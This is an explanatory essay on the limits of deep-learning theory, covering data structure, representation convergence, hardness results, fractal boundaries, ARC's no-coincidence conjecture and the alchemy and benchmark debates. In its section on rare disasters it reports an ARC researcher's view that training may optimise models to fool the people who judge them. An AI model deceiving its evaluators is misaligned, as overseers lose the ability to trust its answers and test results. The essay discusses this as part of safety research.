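In a 2026 debate among readers of *Quick paper review*, one commenter thought that theories of the learning process had become sophisticated but still explained little about leading language models, so the missing complexity was probably in the data. The commenter admitted that theories of data are not yet advanced enough to fill the gap. Writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but it isn't clear how anyone could work that out in advance from only a loss function for each task.

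The reviewer replied that the no-free-lunch theorem is as much about the learner as about the data, since a rock can't generalise from any amount of data. The reviewer added that theory was also sophisticated in 2016, and that year's random-label experiment had already shown that an explanation must refer to what the network is asked to learn. The reviewer also questioned whether an adequate explanation has to exist, in the data or elsewhere.

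The random-label experiment also supports the reviewer's point about the learner, because fully connected networks did much worse than convolutional networks of similar size on the same correctly labelled photographs. Simon and colleagues likewise expect to need both a theory of the structure in data and a theory of how networks learn that structure.

### The argument from complexity

A pessimist could argue as follows:

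1. A theory that predicts what a network learns has to take account of the structure of its data.
2. Natural images and text have no compact description, which is why people need deep learning to process them.
3. A theory of how networks learn from such data therefore can't be compact either.

The no-free-lunch theorem supports the first step. The second is plausible but very hard to establish. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measure the complexity of data by the length of the shortest program that produces them. They note that nobody can verify that this length is large, a limit known since the 1970s. A short description of photographs could exist even though nobody has found one.

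The conclusion doesn't follow even if the second step is true, because a theory may depend on only a few properties of the data. For example, when a deep linear network trains on squared error, the course of training depends only on the correlations among the inputs and between inputs and outputs. Two datasets with the same correlations produce the same training run from the same starting weights, however much they differ otherwise.

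Researchers don't know whether a similarly short list of properties exists for ordinary networks. Simon and colleagues report that in many cases models seem to learn from a small set of statistics. They say it is an open problem which statistics these are and whether they change between models or stages of training.

### What is known about natural data

Many kinds of images and sounds have power-law spectra. In a photograph, for instance, broad areas of light and dark account for much more of the variation than fine detail does, and the amount falls off as a power of the fineness. Power laws of this kind could explain why loss follows a power law too. In a network with a fixed neural tangent kernel, the training error splits into patterns that shrink at different rates. Suppose that pattern number k shrinks at a rate of k^−2 and starts with a share of the error proportional to k^−1.5. By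 time t, the network has mostly learned the patterns with rates above 1/t, which are the first √t of them. The error left in the others is then roughly proportional to:

(√t)^−0.5 = t^−0.25

So training for 16 times as long halves the error. But both exponents in this example depend on the kernel as well as the data, and the kernel changes when a network learns features.

Text also follows a power law, known as Zipf's law, in which a word's frequency is roughly proportional to one divided by its rank, so the tenth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the most common. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words that followed this law exactly, the top 100 would make up a little under half of all text, while the 10,000th would appear about once in 114,000 words. One can use this to estimate how much text a model needs for rare words to appear often enough to be learned. However, Zipf's law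 can't explain most of what a language model learns, because it would still hold if someone shuffled all the words in a library, destroying the grammar and meaning.

Hierarchical models do describe how the parts fit together. Sentences are made of phrases, which are made of words, and objects in a picture are made of smaller parts. Francesco Cagnetta and other theorists study artificial data with this kind of structure. Such data can look enormously varied and still have a short description. For example, a language with four levels of rules and ten symbols at each level, in which every symbol can turn into any of three pairs of symbols from the level below, needs only 120 rules. Expanding a single top-level symbol into a string of 16 symbols takes 15 choices among three options, so it can produce up to 3^15, or about 14 million, different strings.

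Because theorists write the rules of artificial languages themselves, they can study how much data a network needs to discover those rules. Nobody has a comparable list of rules for English or photographs. But Cagnetta and colleagues derived scaling exponents for real text using only two measured statistics, so a partial description of data can be enough for a quantitative prediction.

Single-index models put the structure in the labels instead. The inputs are random, and the correct answer depends on one weighted sum of them. Researchers can use these models to prove results about how many examples a learner needs, but photographs are not random numbers, and no single weighted sum of pixels is enough to distinguish a dog from a cat.

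Image generators are a more realistic case. Diffusion models, which turn random noise into pictures, seem to favour local structure (relations between nearby parts of an image) and to adapt to the shapes in the image. Simon and colleagues cite several studies that assumed these tendencies and accurately predicted aspects of the models' behaviour.

### A shared preference for simplicity

Goldblum and colleagues argue that real datasets are alike in a more general way, because they are simple compared with almost all possible datasets. The no-free-lunch theorem gives every dataset equal weight, and nearly all of them look like noise. At most about two in a million strings of bits can be compressed by 20 bits or more.

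Goldblum and colleagues prove their own version of the theorem, which shows why nobody can learn from such data. If 50,000 photographs are given random labels from ten classes, then with very high probability any classifier that fits into 1,000 bytes has a loss of at least about 2.19 on them, ignoring a constant that depends on the programming language. Guessing has a loss of 2.30, so a classifier this small can hardly fit the random labels, let alone predict new ones. They also used trained networks to compress the real labels of several image collections and of tables of data, often to far below the size that random labels would need.

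They also tested whether networks have a bias towards simple data outside the field they were designed for. They turned tables about subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks into images, with one pixel for each column, and trained small convolutional networks on them. These networks detect patterns among neighbouring pixels, but such patterns are meaningless in these tables. The networks still generalised well, and a bound based on how far each one could be compressed came close to its test error.

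Language models showed a similar bias towards simplicity. The researchers generated number sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15, and measured each sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest formula for it. GPT-3, a 2020 language model, assigned exponentially lower probabilities to sequences as their complexity rose, and the bias was stronger in its largest version than in much smaller versions. Training can't be the only cause, because GPT-2 models with random parameters also produced simple, repetitive sequences far more often than complex ones.

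If real data and networks share a bias towards simplicity, the no-free-lunch theorem is no obstacle to a general theory. That shared bias helps to explain why learning is possible, but it isn't enough to predict which features a network will form or how many examples it will need. The two biases also don't match perfectly. Goldblum and colleagues point out that transformers do a limited amount of computation on each input, so they can't carry out many simple algorithms that would generalise well, and they fail on some simple problems with a recursive structure.

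### Do different networks learn the same thing?

If the structure of data largely determines what networks learn, different networks should end up alike, and their outputs sometimes do. Simon and colleagues describe an experiment in which diffusion models with quite different architectures produced almost identical images from the same random noise.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that internal representations are converging too, even between models of images and models of text. It called the end point "platonic" after Plato's idea of a perfect reality behind appearances. One of its main tests used 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia. For each image, the researchers found the ten others that a vision model represented most similarly, then did the same for the captions with a language model. The score is the share of the ten that match,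 which would be about 1% by chance. Better language models had higher scores.

How far this holds depends on the measure of similarity. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two reasons why larger models can look more alike by accident. Some measures give wide layers higher scores even when the representations are unrelated. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deep models have more pairs to choose from. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by repeatedly shuffling which captions were paired with which images to see what scores arise by chance.

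Linear CKA is a common measure that compares the similarities among all the examples at once. With this measure, the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while with the nearest-neighbour score it stayed at about 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks are converging on which items are neighbours but not on the overall arrangement.

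Later papers in 2026 disputed where to draw the line:

- You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, looked at the shortest set of links that connects all the examples. Better models agreed more on these links as well, even though they span the whole dataset. Agreement was much weaker when the lengths of the links also had to match.
- *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) reports that the corrected CKA score still shows a trend with model size when one prepares the data as Huh and colleagues did. It therefore treats global convergence as an open question.
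- Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, enlarged the set of images and captions. For one pair of models, the nearest-neighbour score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million, while pairs of models of the same type remained stable.

The number of available matches explains the last result. In a small collection, the nearest match to a picture of a car may be the only other car, so both models match the picture to it. In a collection of millions, the vision model can match the picture to a car in the same pose, while the language model can match it to a caption about the same make. Agreement remained stable when Koepke and colleagues let the number of neighbours grow with the collection. They concluded that the models share broad categories but arrange the details within them differently.

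They also found that the trend with ability levelled off for recent language models. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) attribute this partly to poor captions. With detailed captions written by people, agreement with a vision model rose with scores on the MMLU exam questions across 21 language models (correlation 0.66). Agreement had no significant relationship with scores on school mathematics problems. The nearest-neighbour score between vision and language models was a little above 0.3 at best, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same type.

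Together these results support a limited kind of convergence, in which networks group roughly the same things together. This helps theory because a result about one model is more likely to apply to another if both have learned similar categories. But a theory can't predict how far representations converge until researchers settle what counts as similar, which Simon and colleagues list as an open problem.

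### A patchwork of fragments

Other researchers doubt that the knowledge inside even a single network is unified. In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) says a system understands something if its internal model tracks real regularities and supports reliable predictions. Freeborn thinks networks often meet this standard, but that their understanding is "only weakly unifying". It consists of many fragments that each work in their own area, whereas a scientist would look for a few principles that apply everywhere.

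The geometry of networks makes this plausible. A network of rectified linear units divides its possible inputs into regions and computes a separate linear function in each one. Freeborn trained a network with about 700 parameters to reproduce a smooth landscape with a hill and a crater. The formula for the landscape fits on one line, but the network approximated it with many flat facets. Those facets came from the network, not the target, so even a perfect theory of data would not show what form a network's knowledge takes.

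*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) proposes a related hypothesis, that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured" and "entangled" representations. In a fractured representation, a network splits what could be a single piece of knowledge into separate pieces. For instance, a network that draws faces might have unrelated mechanisms for the left and right eyes. In an entangled representation, changing one behaviour also changes others that should be independent of it. The hypothesis challenges the widespread belief that representations improve as models grow.

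The evidence for convergence is compatible with a patchwork, because nearest-neighbour scores measure which things a network treats as similar, not how it computes the similarity. Two networks could use quite different fragments to group animals in the same way, and Koepke and colleagues cite work in which networks behaved alike although their internal representations differed.

A patchwork doesn't rule out a unified theory either, since the theory could describe how fragments form without listing them. The commenter on *Quick paper review* who wanted more theory of data made a comparison with physics. Almost any large collection of particles can behave like a gas, but the point at which a piece of metal breaks can depend on the particular piece. A network's average loss may be like the behaviour of a gas. If Freeborn is right, the network's answer to an unusual question is more like the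 breaking point, because it depends on which fragment covers that question.

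## Do mathematical limits rule out a general theory?

Some pessimists cite mathematical results. Training even a three-unit network can be intractable, gradient descent can imitate any efficient learning algorithm, and no one can prove or disprove from the usual axioms of mathematics that one particular learning task is possible. These results rule out the most ambitious theories, including any quick method for predicting the outcome of every possible training run, but not a theory of how ordinary networks behave on average. Such a theory could miss rare behaviour, which matters most for safety, and researchers disagree about whether that behaviour always has a discoverable explanation.

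### Training three units

Blum and Rivest (1988), in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, studied a network with two hidden units and one output unit. Each unit outputs +1 if the weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold and −1 if it doesn't. Blum and Rivest proved that deciding whether any weights and thresholds fit every example in a given list, each labelled + or −, is NP-complete. A proposed solution to such a problem is easy to check, but nobody knows an algorithm that finds a solution quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

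The proof turns an older NP-complete puzzle into a training set. Suppose a teacher has to divide a class into two groups so that no club has all its members in the same group. There are three pupils. Pupils 1 and 2 form one club, and pupils 2 and 3 form another. The training examples are:

- 000, labelled +
- 100, 010 and 001, one for each pupil, labelled −
- 110 and 011, one for each club, labelled +

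Suppose the output unit outputs + only when both hidden units do. Each pupil's example must then make at least one hidden unit output −, and that unit determines the pupil's group. If the examples for both members of a club made the same unit output −, their weights would add up, and the club's example would make it output − too, although its label is +. Any weights that fit the examples therefore give a solution to the puzzle. Here, pupil 2 goes in one group and pupils 1 and 3 in the other. Blum and Rivest added three inputs and six examples to exclude other kinds of output unit. With 100 pupils, there are about 6 × 10^29 ways to divide the class.

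Training more realistic networks is probably even harder. Abrahamsen and colleagues proved in *Training Neural Networks is ER-complete* that deciding whether a network can reach a given total error is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Experts generally expect this problem to be harder than any NP-complete problem.

Both results concern the worst case. If the experts are right, no fast algorithm can find the best weights for every network and training set, so no theory can prove that gradient descent does. But engineers choose the network as well as the weights, and Blum and Rivest pointed out that examples that are hard for one network may be easy for another. In one version of their network, the output unit checks whether the two hidden units disagree. A single unit can fit any examples this version can if it also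 receives the product of every pair of inputs, which means 4,950 extra inputs for an original 100. A fast standard method can then find its weights. Large modern networks also seem to benefit from their size, since they easily fit even random labels. A theory would have to explain why the networks and data people use avoid the hard cases.

### A network that imitates other learners

Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved that SGD can learn anything that any efficient algorithm can learn from examples. "Efficient" means that the running time and the number of examples grow no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. For every such algorithm, they showed how to build a network of manageable size that reaches almost the same accuracy when SGD trains it on one example at a time. The network works like a computer with a memory:

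1. At each training step, SGD changes the weights in one part of the memory, which then holds a record of the current example.
2. The rest of the network is a logic circuit whose gradients are always zero, so training leaves it alone.
3. After enough examples, the circuit runs the other algorithm on everything in the memory and outputs the answer.

Nobody would train a network this way, and Abbe and Sandon call their own choices "in many ways unreasonable". To store 1,000 examples of 100 bits each, one version needs 200,000 copies of a small memory circuit and a learning rate of about 2 × 10^83.

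The theorem still creates a problem for any theory that claims to cover every network. To predict how well this network does on a task, such a theory would have to predict how well the imitated algorithm does. It would therefore have to cover all efficient learning algorithms, including those unrelated to neural networks and those nobody has invented yet. Abbe and Sandon add that a single network can imitate a master algorithm, which learns whatever any algorithm could learn within fixed limits on time and examples. To predict when that network succeeds, one would have to know which tasks are learnable within those limits. For some tasks, that amounts to knowing whether a particular cipher is secure.

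Theorists can avoid this problem by limiting what their theory covers. Simon and colleagues want learning mechanics to be "humble", and they expect it to fail for many small, handcrafted or otherwise special networks. They accept this in exchange for a simple account of the networks people care about. The universality theorem depends on carefully designed starting weights, whereas engineers usually start from random ones. For random starts, Abbe and Sandon conjecture that training fails on any task whose answers have almost no correlation with the outputs of random networks. If they are right, a quantity defined without any training would identify some tasks that these networks can't learn.

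Universality also disappears after a modest change to the training method. Suppose the label is 1 when an odd number of the bits in a secret subset of the input are 1. Any two different subsets give labels that agree on exactly half of all inputs, so a wrong guess about the subset does no better than chance. SGD can still learn the rule with the right network, because each example gives one equation about the subset, and a modest number of equations is enough to solve for it. If each gradient is instead an average over all possible inputs, it barely depends on the subset, and a tiny amount of noise hides the difference. Abbe and Sandon proved that when the number of input bits n is large, such training can't do noticeably better than guessing in fewer than 2^(n/10) steps, which is over a trillion at n = 400. This limit is itself a piece of theory, because it predicts where a training method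 will fail.

### A task that the axioms cannot settle

In 2019 the computer scientist Shai Ben-David and colleagues described a learning task that nobody can prove possible or impossible from the standard axioms of mathematics. Hart (2019), in *Machine learning and the Continuum Hypothesis*, explains the result and disputes its interpretation.

The motivating example is a website choosing an advertisement. Each advertisement interests a set of visitors, and the site wants one whose set contains most future visitors. In the abstract version, visitors are numbers between 0 and 1, and an unknown probability distribution gives all its weight to finitely many of them. After seeing a random sample, the learner has to name a finite set of numbers. It succeeds if, at least two-thirds of the time, this set contains more than two-thirds of the weight.

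If the visitors were whole numbers, the learner could choose every number up to the largest in its sample. That doesn't work for numbers between 0 and 1, because infinitely many lie below any positive one. Ben-David and colleagues proved that a learner exists for this case only if finitely many sizes of infinity lie between those of the whole numbers and the real numbers. This is a weaker form of the continuum hypothesis, which holds that there are none in between. Mathematicians can't prove or refute either statement from the standard axioms.

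The theorem concerns only one family of sets, and the whole-number version of the same task is easy. A University of Waterloo press release (2019) went much further, concluding that no mathematical method could ever tell whether an AI tool could handle a given task of this general type.

Hart objects that the theorem allows the learner to be any function, including functions that no computer could run. Hart requires the learner to be Borel measurable, a mild condition that practically every function in ordinary use satisfies. Under this requirement, the task is impossible. It becomes possible in principle if fractions replace the real numbers, because one can put all the fractions in a numbered list. An actual computer can represent only finitely many numbers, so a learner could name them all.

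The VC dimension determines what is learnable in yes-or-no classification. Ben-David and colleagues showed that no similar quantity can do this for every type of task. Their theorem rules out one kind of unification, but a theory of neural networks could do without such a quantity.

### A fractal boundary

Even whether training converges or blows up can depend on the settings in a very complicated way. For the one-parameter loss θ², the boundary between the two is a learning rate of 1. In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, Sohl-Dickstein (2024) mapped this boundary for a network with 16 hidden units and 272 parameters, trained on 272 random examples. Each map covers more than 16 million training runs that differ only in the learning rates of the two layers. Sohl-Dickstein doubled the magnification on part of the boundary about 50 times and kept finding new detail. The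 boundary was fractal in all six versions of the experiment, including one with no nonlinear functions and one with a single training example.

A smooth curve has a dimension of 1, while a curve so crinkled that it almost fills the plane has a dimension close to 2. *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025), which reports similar boundaries in transformers, gives the range of Sohl-Dickstein's estimates as 1.17 to 1.98. The higher the dimension, the less extra precision helps. Near a boundary of dimension D, specifying the learning rates ten times more precisely shrinks the region of uncertainty by a factor of 10^(2−D). This factor is 10 for a smooth boundary, 2.8 for a dimension of 1.55 and only 1.05 for 1.98.

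A simple rule such as "keep the learning rate below 1" therefore can't give the exact boundary for these networks. Simpler systems can have fractal boundaries too. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) describes experiments in which adding small waves to simple loss functions made the boundary fractal, once the waves were large enough that the loss curved downwards in places. Researchers still lack a general theory of when such boundaries appear and how crinkled they are.

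However, only the boundary is fractal. Well away from it, a small change in the learning rate doesn't decide whether training succeeds. Sohl-Dickstein notes that parts of the boundary are also smooth, such as where the first layer's learning rate is so small that only the last layer learns. The fine detail matters in practice because the best settings are often close to the boundary, but a theory doesn't need that detail to predict roughly where the boundary is. µP correctly predicts how the highest workable learning rate changes with a network's width, and the edge of stability links the learning rate to sharpness, though neither describes the boundary's fine structure.

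### Is there a shortcut?

More generally, there may be no quicker way to find out what training does than to run it. The physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if predicting its course requires essentially simulating it. For a 2024 essay, "What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?", Wolfram trained very simple grids of cells by making random changes and keeping those that didn't worsen performance. The grids learned their tasks, but usually in ways that had no simple description. Wolfram compares this to building a wall from whatever irregular stones fit, and thinks neural networks work similarly. If so, there may be no general account of how trained networks perform their tasks, although Wolfram also holds that irreducible systems always contain some regularities that science can discover.

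*Exploring Collatz Dynamics with Human-LLM Collaboration* (2026) discusses another possible case of irreducibility. The Collatz process halves a whole number if it is even, triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and then repeats. It reaches 1 in 10 steps from 26, 111 steps from 27, and 18 steps from 28. The paper conjectures that these paths have no general shortcut, but it distinguishes between problems that are hard for known methods and problems that are provably hard. Wolfram's case about neural networks also rests on experiments rather than proof.

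Even if there is no shortcut for computing individual paths, their typical behaviour can be simple. In the number game, going from one odd number to the next typically multiplies the number by about 3/4, so the paths tend to fall.

People also cite Rice's theorem as a reason why nobody can have a general method for understanding networks. Henry Gordon Rice proved in the 1950s that if a property of what programs compute holds for some programs and not others, no algorithm can tell for every program whether it has that property. The proof relies on programs that may run forever, whereas a fixed network does a limited amount of computation on each input and has only finitely many possible inputs. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a method for telling whether such a network is safe. In principle, one could test the digit classifier on every image it could receive. The obstacle is the amount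 of computation rather than undecidability, since with 28 × 28 pixels and 256 levels of brightness, there are about 10^1,888 possible images.

The number game shows that a theorem about a whole family may not settle a single case. As *Exploring Collatz Dynamics with Human-LLM Collaboration* recounts, John Conway proved in 1972 that no algorithm can answer certain questions for every game in a larger family, because some of these games can imitate any computer. Those questions may still be answerable for one particular game. Rice's theorem becomes relevant to an AI agent with unlimited time and memory, because such an agent could run any program. Even then, the theorem rules out only a method that works for every agent, and engineers could still build agents that they know how to check.

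### Averages and rare disasters

Most of these limits concern the worst case or the exact course of a training run, so they leave room for the theory of average behaviour that Simon and colleagues expect. Gases show how accurate such a theory can be. A cubic centimetre of air contains more than 10^19 molecules, and the random fluctuations in its pressure are smaller than one part in a billion.

Turbulence is a closer comparison, because it is as sensitive to small changes as training can be. Engineers can predict the average drag on an aircraft wing, though nobody can forecast every eddy behind it. They rely heavily on measurements and simulations to do so, which suggests that a simple theory of averages may be hard to find even where one is possible.

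The analogy with gases is least helpful for safety. Suppose a model gives a catastrophic answer to one question in a million, and each such answer adds 10 nats to its loss on that question. Its average loss rises by only 0.00001 nats, which is hundreds of times smaller than the error in the best loss forecasts. A tester would need to ask about three million random questions to have a 95% chance of seeing a catastrophic answer. A service that answered 100 million questions a day would give about 100 catastrophic answers in that time.

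People can also search for inputs that make a model fail, so failures may be far more common in use than in random tests. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, describes another difference between models and nature in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. Training has heavily optimised a model's parameters to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, but nothing has optimised nature this way. The researcher therefore thinks it is reasonable to learn about the world from samples, but not to judge a model only by its answers to sample questions.

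### Does surprising behaviour always have a reason?

The Alignment Research Center's work relies on the view, contrary to the pessimists', that a network's surprising behaviour always has an explanation in its structure. *A computational no-coincidence principle*, a paper from the centre, takes this idea from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. If 11% of the digits of π turned out to be 3s, instead of the expected 10%, mathematicians would look for an explanation. Similarly, a trained network has a far lower loss than a random one, which would be an outrageous coincidence if nothing in its structure accounted for it.

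To make the idea precise, the centre stated a conjecture about reversible circuits, which are arrangements of logic gates that never turn two different inputs into the same output. A circuit with 30 input bits and 30 output bits has about a million inputs that end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambles its inputs more or less at random, each of these has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,000 of them should do so. The probability that none do is about 10^−445. Yet none do in a circuit that flips every bit, because an input ending in zeros gives an output ending in ones.

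The conjecture is that every circuit with this property has it for a reason that a computer can check. More precisely, there is a fast program that takes a circuit and a string of advice as input. If the circuit has the property, some reasonably short advice makes the program accept it, but for 99% of random circuits, no advice makes the program accept.

If the figure were 100%, the advice would have to be as reliable as a proof, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false. At 99%, the advice only has to be strong evidence. The centre suspects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms, because nobody could rule out a circuit that has the property by luck. The conjecture's proponents acknowledge that many theoretical computer scientists think it is false. Someone who shares Wolfram's view might say that some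 mathematical facts are true without any simpler reason.

If the conjecture is true and extends to neural networks, it would count against the most pessimistic view of them but would not supply a unified theory. "Short" advice may be longer than a description of the circuit, provided its length grows no faster than a fixed power of the circuit's size. Each network could need its own explanation, and the Alignment Research Center doesn't require it to be understandable to people. If the conjecture is false, circuits that nobody can explain may be common. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) write in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* that we should then expect to find them inside AI models.

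The centre formulated the conjecture in 2023. When *A computational no-coincidence principle* was published, the centre had not worked directly on the conjecture for a while, though its wider plans still partly depended on it. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proves that a slightly weakened version of the conjecture, together with a plausible extra assumption, implies much stronger versions. Dunbar and Aaronson took a first step towards a version for neural networks by working out when a wide, deep network with random weights gives nearly independent outputs for different inputs, as a random function would. Networks of tanh units do this, but networks of rectified linear units do it only if one subtracts about 0.4 from each unit's output. This result identifies networks to which the conjecture might apply, but doesn't test whether it is true of them.

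Meanwhile, the centre had turned to a more concrete goal, set out in *Competing with sampling*. It wants to estimate a network's behaviour from its weights more accurately than one can by running the network on random inputs. In May 2026, *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported success for wide networks with random weights. The method approximates how the distribution of activity changes from layer to layer, without running the network. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. It could also estimate the probabilities of some rare events with errors below 30%, even when those probabilities were about 100 times too small for a similar amount of sampling to measure.

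Safety researchers need estimates like these for trained networks, which the method can't yet handle. Training can create patterns that are too complex for the method's approximations but strongly affect the output. The centre hopes to record these patterns as they form and supply them to the method as advice. It may have to watch all of training, because most cryptographers believe that a finished program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient inspection reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* acknowledges that the centre does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding and using such structure, and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

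## Would more effort or money have produced a theory?

Mathematical limits don't rule out a theory of how ordinary networks behave on average, so the lack of one may have more practical causes. Researchers gain more by improving a network than by explaining it, companies keep their best methods secret, and funders have spent far less on theory than industry has on building models. These conditions have probably slowed theorists, but they can't be the whole explanation, because small networks like the digit classifier have been open to everyone since the 1990s and theorists can't derive their performance either.

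### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht won the "test of time" award at NIPS. "Machine learning has become alchemy," Rahimi said in the acceptance speech (Synced, 2017). In *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), a teacher of cryptography explains that the field was relying on more and more tricks that worked well but that people understood very poorly, and that alchemists had also made many practical discoveries.

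One of Rahimi's examples was batch normalisation, a popular technique that rescales each unit's activity so that its average and spread stay the same from batch to batch. It makes networks easier to train, but Rahimi said nobody understood it. Other examples showed how fragile training could be. Users of TensorFlow, Google's software for neural networks, had found that gradient descent could end up in a very different place if the computer added the same numbers in a different order. The order matters slightly because computers round their results. At a common level of precision, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds to 100,000,000, so subtracting 100,000,000 after adding the 1 gives 0, while subtracting it before gives 1.

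Rahimi and Recht qualified two of the examples a few days later in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017). In one, training had broken down after a small change in how the software rounded numbers. This turned out to be a bug. The new rounding had changed a setting in the optimiser Adam from its usual 0.999 to exactly 1, which made Adam divide by zero at each step.

The other was a two-layer network on which gradient descent failed to settle at a local minimum. A colleague objected that its condition number, 10^20, seemed too high. For a bowl-shaped loss, the condition number is the largest curvature divided by the smallest. When it is 100,000, a learning rate suited to the steepest direction removes only about 1/100,000 of the error in the shallowest direction at each step. Rahimi and Recht reran the network with a condition number of 100,000 and saw similar behaviour.

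Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, called the speech insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics and the steam engine before thermodynamics. Theorists naturally study simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only when it becomes important in practice. LeCun also thought the criticism was dangerous. Researchers had once abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, despite good results, because nobody could guarantee that training would converge. He compared this to looking for your car keys under a street light when you know you lost them elsewhere, and told Rahimi to work on the theory instead of complaining.

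In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi wrote, "I don't think the problem is one of theory". He thought newcomers found the field mystifying because experts talked about entire models instead of small building blocks, and he wanted experts to share their intuitions through simple experiments and theorems. The addendum likewise calls for controlled experiments like those of physicists, and objects that "empiricism" had come to mean beating benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models.

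The two therefore disagreed less about theory than the word "alchemy" suggested. LeCun's examples show that a technology can succeed for a long time without a theory. They are weaker evidence that a theory will eventually follow, because he chose cases in which one did.

### Untested explanations

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, describe how a guess can pass for an explanation. The paper that introduced batch normalisation said the technique works by reducing "internal covariate shift", meaning changes in the distribution of a network's internal activity during training. It never specified how to measure these changes, and later work suggested the explanation might be wrong. Other researchers nevertheless repeated the explanation as a well-known fact. Lipton and Steinhardt warn that people neglect a question if they wrongly believe someone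 has answered it.

Researchers can also try to explain an effect that doesn't exist. For example, several papers had credited improvements in language models to new architectures. But when Gábor Melis and colleagues tuned the competing models equally well, the best results came from the LSTM, a recurrent network that had hardly changed since 1997, so the newer designs had no advantage for a theory to explain.

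More mathematics doesn't necessarily help. Early in Lipton's doctorate, an experienced colleague advised adding equations to a paper because reviewers tend to take them as a sign of technical depth. The paper that introduced Adam includes a theorem about convex losses, which have no separate valleys. But Adam is mainly used on neural networks, whose losses are not convex. Other researchers later found that the proof was wrong, yet Adam works well anyway. Eight years after *Troubling Trends*, Simon and colleagues still warn young theorists that conferences tend to reward technical complexity and undervalue simplicity. If they are right, some of the effort that goes into theory produces difficult theorems that explain little.

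Lipton and Steinhardt picked examples, including several from their own papers, and did not measure how common these habits are. They discuss the objection that careless research may be faster overall, just as SGD usually beats gradient descent on the full dataset even though its individual steps are less accurate. For example, the paper on the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest combined several techniques without testing each one separately, and some later proved unnecessary. But the experiments were so expensive and the results so important that waiting for such tests might not have been worthwhile. Lipton and Steinhardt reply that many of the papers behind deep learning's success reported careful experiments, so low standards don't explain the field's progress.

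### What benchmarks reward

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes an "iron rule" of machine learning, under which researchers justify a new algorithm largely by showing that it beats the best previous score on a relevant benchmark, without having to know why it does.

In *Data Science at the Singularity*, Donoho (2023) attributes the rapid progress of AI to three practices: sharing data, sharing code, and competing on public challenges with agreed scores. Together, these practices let a researcher rerun another team's experiment, or a modified version of it, within minutes of hearing about it. Good ideas then spread quickly, even if no one can explain why they work.

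Moritz Hardt, who helped run the random-label experiment, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in his essay *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*. Statisticians advised keeping test data locked away, because people who try many models on the same test may pick one that does well by luck. Machine learning researchers instead put their test sets on the internet, and more than 15,000 papers have used one of these datasets, CIFAR-10. Yet the rankings of models held up. Researchers built ImageNot, a dataset that matched ImageNet in size but contained very different, noisy material from the web. When they trained the main ImageNet architectures on it from scratch, the models ranked in the same order. Accuracy scores, however, generally do not carry over from one dataset to another.

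Engineers can use a benchmark to choose which design to copy, but it reveals little about why the design works. The score may not even show what the model has learned. Lipton and Steinhardt cite a study of a reading test based on news articles, where 73% of the questions could be answered from a single sentence and only 2% required several. The rest were ambiguous or contained errors.

Trial and error is also quick when networks are small. If a network takes ten minutes to train, an engineer can try twelve learning rates in two hours. A theory that supplied a good one would save those two hours but might take years to develop. When one training run costs millions of dollars, developers can't afford twelve, and this is where they have found scaling laws and µP most useful. As models grow more expensive, developers have a stronger incentive to pay for predictions, though not necessarily for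 explanations.

Donoho's account suggests that competition may have hindered theory in another way. After the 2012 ImageNet contest, industry spent billions of dollars on deep learning. Donoho thinks the same investment in other methods would have produced similar progress, and he cites an architecture that could have matched the 2012 winner while being easier to analyze mathematically. If he is right, theorists are struggling partly because the field happened to settle on a technology that is hard to analyze. But nobody can test this directly, and matching the 2012 winner is much easier than matching a modern language model.

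### A moving target

Theorists need years to understand a type of network, and engineers may have replaced it by then. Recurrent networks were the standard tool for text until transformers replaced them. After 2016, many theorists tried to explain why overparameterised image classifiers generalise so well, but many of today's language models are not overparameterised.

Trial and error also makes the parts of a network harder to study separately. Rahimi and Recht point out that engineers adjust an architecture until gradient descent, or a variant such as Adam, can train it. Because the architecture was chosen to suit the old optimiser, a new one that lowers the training error faster can give a worse test error, and a theorist who studies the optimiser alone will miss this.

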